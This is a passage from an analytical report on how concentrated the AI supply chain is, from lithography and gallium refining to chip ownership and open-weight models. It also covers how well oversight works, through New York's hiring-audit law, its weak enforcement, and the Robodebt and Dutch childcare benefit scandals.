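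Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises upstream, towards the raw inputs. Public debate about competition in AI mostly concerns the companies that make models, where the index is lowest. The index is highest for ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and for a little-known metal refined in China. Merger reviews can do little about either, because no US authority can create a competitor to ASML or break up China's refineries.

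The obstacle in electricity is the wait for a grid connection rather than a dominant seller, so this scale doesn't measure it. A typical new power plant in the United States now waits about five years to connect, up from less than two in 2008.

The low score for models is somewhat doubtful because it comes from one day's traffic in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models. People who choose such a service want to switch between models, so they probably use a wider range of them than people who just open ChatGPT. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's activity that month, which also suggests that its customers are unusual. Akimitsu labels the score a proxy.

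The index also counts companies for models, cloud and chips but countries for minerals. Grouping companies by country can only raise the score, because the index adds up squared shares. Frontier model developers score about 500 when counted by company and more than 5,000 when counted by country, about the same as rare-earth mining. The rise from models to lithography is unaffected, because all those figures count companies. The minerals belong on the same scale only if a country behaves like a single supplier. China has done so with gallium. It required export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. This is better evidence of power than China's 99 per cent share, because it shows that China was able and willing to restrict supply.

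Akimitsu argues that countries built this concentration rather than inheriting it from geology. For every mineral with reported reserves, mining is more concentrated than the ore in the ground, and refining is more concentrated still where figures exist. Graphite's concentration score rises from 1,833 for reserves to 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for refining. China has 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt. Gallium has no ore of its own, so producers recover it while processing aluminium ore. Western plants handle about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it.

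The figures show that the rest of the world does not lack the raw material. Refining is therefore concentrated by choice, but only in a loose sense. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared, and each decision made commercial sense by itself. Geology still matters for cobalt, because the Democratic Republic of the Congo holds half the reserves. A country that decides today to build a refinery will wait years for it, and in the meantime the dominant producer can cut its prices until the newcomer gives up.

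A rise in the price of gallium would hardly matter to chip makers. If an input accounts for a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ per cent. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost (an invented figure), doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by 0.1 per cent. The danger is that a supplier refuses to sell at any price, and market shares don't measure how likely that is.

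A supplier with a high market share may still be unable to raise its prices. It may have won its share by being better, a large customer may bargain hard, or new competitors may be able to enter quickly. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro for this warning and replies that these layers have few ready substitutes, so a high score reflects a real bottleneck. That is convincing for lithography but less so for AI chips, because the biggest customers have started to design their own. Akimitsu gives one firm about 86 per cent of the AI chip market, while Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Nvidia's share at about 70 per cent and forecasts a decline. Some of the difference probably depends on whether one counts the chips that Google and Amazon make for their own data centres.

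### Who owns the chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns the AI chips that the industry has bought so far, whereas market shares mostly describe recent sales. It finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. People in the industry call these five companies hyperscalers because of the size of their data-centre fleets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the total, mostly in chips of its own design.

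Nobody publishes an inventory of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates their number by dividing the revenue that chip makers report by estimated prices. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides that half between companies using analysts' estimates, such as the research firm Omdia's estimate that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000. Epoch then checks the results against each company's capital spending and sometimes adjusts them. For example, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 revenue from about 11 to about 13 per cent because Meta's spending had grown so fast.

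Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100. One of Google's recent chips performs about 2.3 times as many basic operations per second as an H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100s. Epoch warns that the conversion is approximate, since chips also differ in memory and software, and an H100-equivalent may be more useful for some jobs than others.

These steps leave a margin of error of at least several points. Epoch AI has also reported that the same five companies control about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60 per cent. Both versions show a rise, and that finding is probably safer than the exact shares. Both also cast doubt on Stead and Hobbs's statement that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds. Epoch gives Meta roughly a tenth of the world total, so even on the higher figure the other four hyperscalers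 together would have had only about 61 per cent at the end of 2025.

Five companies own 71 per cent of AI computing capacity, but ownership is still far less concentrated than the production of the components, and on these figures its HHI is probably below the American threshold of 1,800. Google's 25 per cent contributes 625 points. If the other four split their combined 46 per cent equally, they would add about 530, for a total of roughly 1,150. An unequal split would raise this somewhat. Customers might worry more about how the five behave, since a handful of companies can copy one another's terms without any one of them dominating.

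### Owners, tenants and rivals

The companies that train the most capable models often own very little of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five of them were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
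| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that customers had bought about 20 million by then and that perhaps 16 million were running. The five developers therefore used just under 40 per cent of the running chips, or closer to half if chips take longer to install than Epoch assumes. The rest went to smaller developers, scientific and image models, and the software that chooses which posts and advertisements people see.

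OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing power they use, often from competitors. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and Google sells its own Gemini models. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, another competitor. The data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The contract also covers part of a second site and costs up to $15 billion a year.

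Deals like this seem to count against the chokepoint theory, which predicts that an owner with a competing product will favour itself. Here a competitor rented out an entire data centre. But Epoch thinks Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price, and a rival that can charge a large premium has some power even if it never refuses to rent. Judging how much power the landlord has would require seeing the contract terms, including how soon it can end the lease, who gets new chips first, and whether the tenant can move its work elsewhere. OpenAI has reduced its dependence on any one supplier by adding Amazon and Google to its existing suppliers, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

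Legal ownership can be just as unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies informally and notes that outside investors own part of some data centres and that others are collateral for loans. A lender has no say today in what a data centre is used to train, but might gain one if the borrower stopped paying.

Two trends may strengthen the position of whoever holds capacity. The first is scarcity, which lets them choose which customers to supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold, and by May 2026 the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30 per cent. The second is that the leading developers are growing faster than the industry. Suppose two developers together use 20 per cent of the world's capacity and quadruple their use every year while the total triples. They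 would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of compute spending in November 2026 at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Such rates are unlikely to last five years, because there isn't enough money, but even two more years of them would make the use of capacity considerably more concentrated than it was in 2025.

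### Countries and governments

Concentration looks much higher when measured by country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including Chinese-made chips. Those two shares alone give an HHI of about 5,300, which is higher than if two countries each held half of the capacity.

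The figure for China depends heavily on the method. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch's ownership data, which exclude smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. China is far behind by either measure. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about fourteen times the estimated capacity of the one Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Europe has even less computing power. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less than a single American cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic.

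A country's share of AI chips shows where the chips are, and so which government could seize them, regulate them or cut off their electricity. It doesn't measure who benefits from them, because a company in Lagos can rent chips in Virginia. Their location affects that company only if the US government or the cloud company decides to exclude it.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a dataset of about 500 large AI systems, companies' share of total performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in early 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20 per cent. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with about 28,000 chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000. The largest company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the largest public ones 1.9-fold, a difference that compounds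 to a factor of about eight over six years.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues think the distribution is broadly representative, but the gaps are probably not random. Google, for example, discloses little about where it deploys its own chips, whereas public laboratories tend to announce their machines. The public share in 2025 was therefore probably lower than in the dataset, and it has probably fallen since, given how much companies have spent. Public computing programmes are starting from this very small share of capacity.

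### Counting ties instead of sales

Researchers can also study concentration by counting relationships between organisations. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 developers of large models and searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs about them from each month since November 2022. They then used a language model to extract every supply deal, investment, partnership and lawsuit it could find. The map draws on more than 13,000 documents and covers about 9,700 organisations.

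An index based on ties like these can be very low even when one company makes nearly all the sales. Suppose a company with 90 per cent of sales has ten customers, and forty small rivals have one customer each. By sales, the HHI is about 8,100. By ties, the large company has 20 per cent and each rival has 2 per cent, so the index is 20² + 40 × 2², or 560, which corresponds to about eighteen equal firms. (Network researchers often write shares as fractions, which would turn 560 into 0.056.) The sales index is much more useful for finding chokepoints, because it measures how much of the supply would vanish if one company stopped selling. The index based on ties measures how widely the deals are spread.

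A map of ties reveals things that sales figures don't show. It can show that a chip maker has invested in a developer that buys its chips, or that money has gone in a circle through three companies and made each look more valuable. But private deals never appear on the map, and coverage is best around the 36 companies where the search began, so a company with many ties may simply be one that reporters write about.

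### Falling prices and models anyone can download

The strongest evidence against a growing concentration of power is how quickly AI is getting cheaper for people who own no infrastructure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $1 in two years. Estimates vary widely with the task and the level of performance required. In earlier data, Epoch AI found declines of ninefold to 900-fold a year, including fortyfold for matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions.

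These figures track the price of a fixed level of performance, but competitors keep moving to better models. A law firm that can afford last year's best model gains little over an opponent with this year's. Falling prices help most where a fixed standard is good enough, such as translating a letter from the welfare office or checking a lease. Staying at the frontier remains expensive. The hyperscalers' capital spending reached $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch projects $770 billion for the year.

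Open-weight models limit how much any one developer can withhold. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag has grown slightly, from about three months in October 2025.

On some tests, open-weight models lag further behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of six to seven months in cyber skills, as of October 2026, and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to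 ten months on those with private questions. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

A lag of four to ten months considerably weakens the chokepoint argument for models, because a developer that cut off a customer would set it back by less than a year. But this protection depends on a few companies. Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which could stop publishing them at any time. A fixed lag also matters more when progress is faster, because each month then covers a larger difference in ability.

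Wider access can also cause harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker wouldn't need to control a chokepoint to do the same. Conversely, a company could be the only supplier of something essential for decades without harming anyone, provided it filled every order at a reasonable price.

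## Measurements: how much oversight exists and how well it works

Oversight is harder to measure than ownership of AI chips, which researchers can estimate from sales figures, because an agency can enforce a law badly and a company can publish a report that nobody reads. The best evidence comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial software, and researchers, civil-rights advocates and a state auditor have examined how it works.

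The law applies to employers in the city that use an automated tool to screen applicants or decide promotions. Each year the employer must hire an independent auditor to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. But the law sets no minimum result, so an employer can go on using a tool after a bad audit. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, explain that the law relies on publicity instead. In theory, job seekers would make better-informed choices, which would push employers and software vendors towards fairer tools, and auditors would spread good practice.

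### What an audit measures

The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool picks members of different groups. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 male applicants and 30 of 150 female applicants. The selection rates are 30 per cent and 20 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67. US agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence that a practice disadvantages a group. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, since an employer may be able to justify a lower ratio and may still be breaking the law with a higher one.

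Some tools score every applicant, and the employer decides who advances. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median. The auditor reports a perfect ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

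The ratio also lacks a baseline, because no law requires employers to publish the same figure for their human recruiters. An applicant who reads that a tool scored 0.67 can't tell whether a recruiter would have been fairer.

### Most employers publish nothing

In the autumn of 2023, Wright, Muenster and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites as a diligent job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each site (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports posted by 18 of 391 employers, notices to applicants posted by 13, and both posted by 11. Not all of the 391 were hiring in New York at the time, but the rates were almost as low among the 267 that were.

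Employers that have posted nothing may not be breaking the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Each employer judges for itself whether it uses a tool in one of these ways, so two companies can use the same program and honestly reach opposite answers. A company that has posted nothing may have no such tool, a tool that falls outside the law, or an audit it does not want to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

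An employer with a bad result also has good reason to hide it. At $1,500 a day, a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year, but a federal discrimination case can cost much more. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to bring such a case, so an employer's lawyers may well prefer to risk the fine. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

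The published results are therefore probably better than typical. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, whereas auditors said in interviews that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level.

The students' sample has its own bias, since it came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates. Warehouses and shops may behave differently. The students also searched only a few months after the law took effect, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

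More encouragingly, one company told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York, though it still uses them elsewhere. The law evidently changed that employer's behaviour, but nobody knows whether applicants fare any better with its recruiters than they did with the software.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results from a later and larger collection in *Auditing the Audits*. They gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. They found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits, and 53 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

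That figure and the nine low ratios out of 386 can both be right, though a headline about either could mislead. Wright and colleagues' reports contained about thirty ratios each, because auditors calculate one for every race, each sex and many combinations of the two. If each ratio had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, about half of all reports would contain at least one low ratio. The low ratios probably cluster in certain tools, which would make that share smaller. All the low ratios in the larger collection involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

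The larger problem is what the audits leave out. In 83 per cent of them, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and there are x applicants whose group is unknown, then the group's true selection rate must lie within these limits:

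s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

In the earlier example, the tool selected 30 of 150 women. Suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 15 per cent and their ratio 0.5. If it selected them all, the rate would be 40 per cent and the ratio 1.33. The reported ratio of 0.67 is therefore consistent with either a severe disadvantage for women or an advantage.

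On this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the figure would be 28 per cent. The second assumption is more realistic, but people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do, and auditors cannot find out how.

The auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Some minimum is reasonable, because a rate calculated from six people means very little. But the rule often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results, so the audits provide little information about some of the people most likely to need the law's protection.

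Some audits have little to do with the employer that posted them. An auditor may pool data from many employers that use the same tool, and readers often can't tell how much of it, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to share the same underlying analyses. Auditors may also use test data when there isn't enough real data, as 16 per cent of the reports did. At least one audit used applicant scores from a random-number generator, which will treat every group equally regardless of how the tool treats them.

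Even the method of calculating ratios varied between audits. The law compares each group with the most successful one, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits contained one that did. Gerchick and one of her five co-authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but they have published their data and code, so readers can check the count.

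### The auditors' side

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners in the second half of 2023. Most liked the spirit of the law but agreed that it did not work very well. One compared it to the first pancake, a bad but necessary first attempt.

Many of the auditors' difficulties began with access to data. The law places duties on the employer, but the company that built the tool usually holds the data and may be based far from New York. One auditor said they had to be aggressive with a vendor to get the necessary records, and others ran into non-disclosure agreements. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed they were half men and half women because the country's population is, which makes any comparison between the sexes worthless. The first auditor also pointed out that the city gave so little guidance on sampling that a dishonest firm could pick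 whichever rows gave the best result.

The interviewees also disagreed about who counts as independent. The law bars auditors with a financial stake in the employer or the tool, but some auditors also sold advice to the clients they audited, on how to prepare for the audit or what to do afterwards. Two interviewees noted that American law forbids financial auditors to sell certain other services to companies they audit. Some employers had another department do the audit and called that independent. One auditor, however, argued that working closely with clients produced better data and therefore a better audit. Interviews can't settle this, but experiments in other industries have tested whether it matters who pays the auditor.

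Sixteen people are a small, self-selected group, and auditors have a commercial interest in laws that require more auditing. But public comments support their account of how the law became so narrow. Groves and colleagues also read the 46 comments the city received on its final draft rules in January 2023. Civil-society groups frequently asked the city to drop the condition that a tool must "substantially assist" a decision, arguing that employers would use it to exempt themselves. Industry commenters wanted to keep the condition, and the city kept it.

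The 2020 argument about infrastructure gaps risks becoming circular if people look for a gap only after they have found a harm. Here, critics named the weakness before the law took effect, and their prediction seems to have come true. The episode also fits the opposite causal explanation, in which those who already have power shape the institutions meant to check them. But the critics' prediction was about whether employers would take part, and nobody has measured whether discrimination is better or worse as a result. Wright and colleagues think the law makes this impossible to find out, because researchers don't know which employers use the tools and cannot follow their results over time.

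### A regulator that waited for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement ineffective. The Comptroller's staff had reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and tested it by posing as members of the public.

Enforcement depended mainly on complaints, so the auditors called 311, the city's general information line, with test complaints. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that call handlers often directed callers to other agencies, and told one to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department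 had received very few real complaints and had not looked into why.

Misdirected calls can explain only part of this. To complain, applicants must suspect that software rejected them, know that a law regulates such software, and believe that it covers the employer's tool. The employer holds most of that information. Applicants also cannot sue under the law, so if the department does nothing, they must bring an ordinary discrimination claim, which is much harder to prove.

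The department had once looked for violations itself, by reviewing 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, concerning matters such as the quality of the audit, the independence of the auditor and where the employer had posted the results. Nobody has tested these in a hearing, and one company could account for several, so they do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

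The 32 companies were also unusual in that all of them had published something, because the department took them from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. If inspectors missed that much among employers making some effort to comply, they had little chance of catching those that published nothing.

Lack of legal power does not seem to be the main cause. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no authority to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it may do so and rarely does. The department could also have drawn on technical staff at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but it did not consult them when it judged possible violations, and it left its own enforcement workbook unused. Counting the city's AI experts would not have revealed any of this. A regulator's staff and budget show what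 it could do, so measuring its oversight also requires knowing how many cases it opened and what it found.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because a complaint line that loses most of its calls will produce little evidence of non-compliance. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better routing of complaints and more use of technical experts. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt would benefit from stricter enforcement because they work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. However, their account agrees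 with DLA Piper's on the main facts.

### What changed in 2026

The department now has a more combative head, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes his first ten months. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Law firms have a reason to make enforcement sound imminent, but the department blamed its record on a lack of resources, and that explanation is now weaker.

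Levine's plan for AI emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. For hiring tools, this will help most with employers that admit the law covers them but have published poor audits or none. It will help less with employers that have decided the law doesn't apply to them, unless inspectors demand to see how they use their software. More inspectors can make these checks more often, but the law still has the definition that lets so many employers say they aren't covered.

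New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, which could begin to fill in the missing evidence about outcomes. Queens Ledger's *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill* describes a proposal for an office within the department to handle complaints that a use of AI broke consumer protection law. One of its examples is a shop owner who loses a line of credit because of a risk score she cannot see or appeal. A dedicated office would probably keep complaints from getting lost, but it would still depend on people knowing that they have something to complain about.

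The city government has a similar problem with its own software. City & State (2026) reported in August on another audit by the State Comptroller, which found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. Agencies may be using more AI or reporting it more honestly, and the list alone doesn't show which.

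### Scores and counts

No other AI oversight law has attracted this much scrutiny, so comparisons between companies and countries depend on cruder measures. The best-known measure for companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led index that scores major AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to the questions and companies added to the index in 2025.

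The index measures disclosure, and New York shows that disclosure can come with little oversight. An employer there could satisfy a checklist by posting a complete audit based on random numbers. Similarly, a developer can earn credit for describing how it monitors misuse even if no outsider has ever checked. A low score is more informative, because outsiders can hardly oversee practices that a company won't describe.

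Incident counts come closer to measuring harm. The AI Incident Database, which collects mainly press reports, added 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*. But the count depends on both how many harms occur and how many reporters notice. If the press reported 1 per cent of 10,000 harms one year and 3 per cent of 8,000 the next, the count would rise from 100 to 240 while harm fell by a fifth. Such a database is useful for learning how systems fail, but it tends to make countries with a healthy press look worst. It also omits harms that nobody has detected, which are the most relevant to the 2020 argument.

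The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, published in 2024, scores 174 economies on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation, and regulation and ethics. Rich countries generally score higher, which is a reason for caution, because economists have found that indicators of good institutions can partly measure wealth. A national score would also be of little use in judging a case like New York's, where the city had the law, the agency and the experts, but the calls went to the wrong office.

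### Legal help and local news

People treated badly by an automated system often need a lawyer, and most poor Americans cannot get one. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income people got no legal help, or not enough, for 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems. The estimate covers problems ranging from evictions to medical debt and does not show how often a lawyer would have changed the result. But it suggests that a right to challenge an algorithm in court would be of little use to many of the people who most need it.

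Local newspapers can find a pattern of bad decisions when each victim sees only one. *The State of Local News* (2025), from Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, counted 213 American counties with no local news source and estimated that about 50 million people had little or no access to local news. Counting outlets probably understates the loss, since a paper can survive with one reporter and a lot of news-agency stories. The count also doesn't distinguish papers that cover high-school football from those whose reporters read city contracts, although only the second kind is likely to notice that the welfare office has bought a faulty program.

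The weaknesses of Local Law 144 lasted for years, even though New York has more reporters and lawyers than almost anywhere else in the country. Students and civil-rights researchers had documented most of the problems by 2024, but they couldn't compel employers to answer questions, and the department with that power rarely used it.

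## Case reports: automated systems whose harms went on for years

Nobody knows how many job applicants New York's hiring tools have wrongly rejected. There is much better evidence about three other automated systems, in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, because inquiries there could demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The inquiries established who suffered, who had given warning and, in many cases, who had ignored it. All three systems were simple compared with today's AI, and the Australian one did little more than divide a year's income into 26 equal fortnightly amounts.

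### Robodebt

Australians who claim unemployment or student benefits report their income each fortnight, and their benefit falls as their income rises. The tax office also has income figures from employers, but often only for the whole year. In 2015 the government approved a scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, that automatically compared the two sets of figures. If they differed and the recipient could not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered and recalculated the benefit.

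Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13, when she properly draws benefits. Her income for the year is $26,000, so averaging assigns her $1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose also that the full benefit is $600 and that it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 (these figures are invented). On an income of $1,000 she would be entitled to only

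600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = $200

The system therefore calculates that she received $400 too much in each of 13 fortnights. It bills her for $5,200, plus a 10 per cent penalty of $520, although she owes nothing.

The mistake does not cancel out over the year. Averaging also implies that the government underpaid her by $200 in each fortnight she worked, or $2,600 in all, but a scheme that credited her with this would still have billed her for the other $2,600. This is because a benefit can't fall below zero, however much someone earns. Averaging takes surplus income from fortnights when her benefit was already zero and counts it in fortnights when it reduces her benefit. Only people with steady incomes avoid this error.

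Deanna Amato's real debt arose in much the same way. In evidence quoted by Austaxpolicy, she said she had worked full-time for the first half of a year and then claimed a student benefit. She said the system had obviously averaged her wages over all twelve months.

A Royal Commission investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints its overview. Before Robodebt, officials had reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details before claiming money back. By late 2016 the new system was sending 20,000 notices a week. Recipients had to disprove a debt with payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Only about 40 per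 cent of people had responded in the pilots, so officials could expect to bill most of the rest by default.

The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts worth $1.751 billion. Some of these people may have owed something, but averaging couldn't show who or how much. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

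Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. That year, the department that made the payments found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts its staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The proposal that then went to Cabinet did not mention averaging.

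By January 2017 the media were widely reporting wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating. Senior officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, then handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer mattered. The Ombudsman's report that April did not question the scheme's legality, and ministers used the report against critics for years. The investigation probably prolonged the harm, because critics now had to argue against the Ombudsman as well as the government.

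Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people can challenge benefit decisions, also ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those claimants' cases and otherwise ignored the rulings. It did not appeal, so no higher body considered the question. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so later claimants had little chance of learning that others had won.

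The department tried something similar in court. When a recipient, Masterton, challenged a debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case. An agency that can settle every case it is about to lose may never face a general ruling. This time, however, the department also asked for the Solicitor-General's opinion, which in September confirmed that averaging could not establish a debt without other evidence. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the practice would stop. Shortly afterwards the government formally settled Amato's case, and the court declared that her averaged income did not prove a debt. Legal aid lawyers had run both cases.

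Most of the safeguards in this case already existed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and most would repair something that was already in place. For example, it recommended that departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the tribunal publish its decisions on benefits. One of the few new institutions it suggested was a body to audit automated decisions, and even that could be part of an existing agency.

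If unlawful orders fail when people can refuse them, removing the staff who used to review each file would explain the scheme. This explains how the scheme started better than why it continued. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff, but the department still kept raising debts. People on short contracts are poorly placed to refuse an instruction.

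### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. Between 2004 and 2019 it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded back everything they had ever received, sometimes because of a very small mistake, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). NL Times (2020) reports that the authority stopped allowances without giving reasons and treated dual nationality as grounds for suspicion. From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning program to choose which claims to check, and one of the program's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

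The program affected who came under suspicion, but the repayment rule caused most of the harm. If the authority had picked claims at random, the burden would have fallen more evenly across nationalities, but a missing signature could still have cost a family tens of thousands of euros. With a milder rule, the same biased program would have done much less harm. Writers who treat the scandal mainly as a story about an algorithm tend to overlook the role of the repayment rule.

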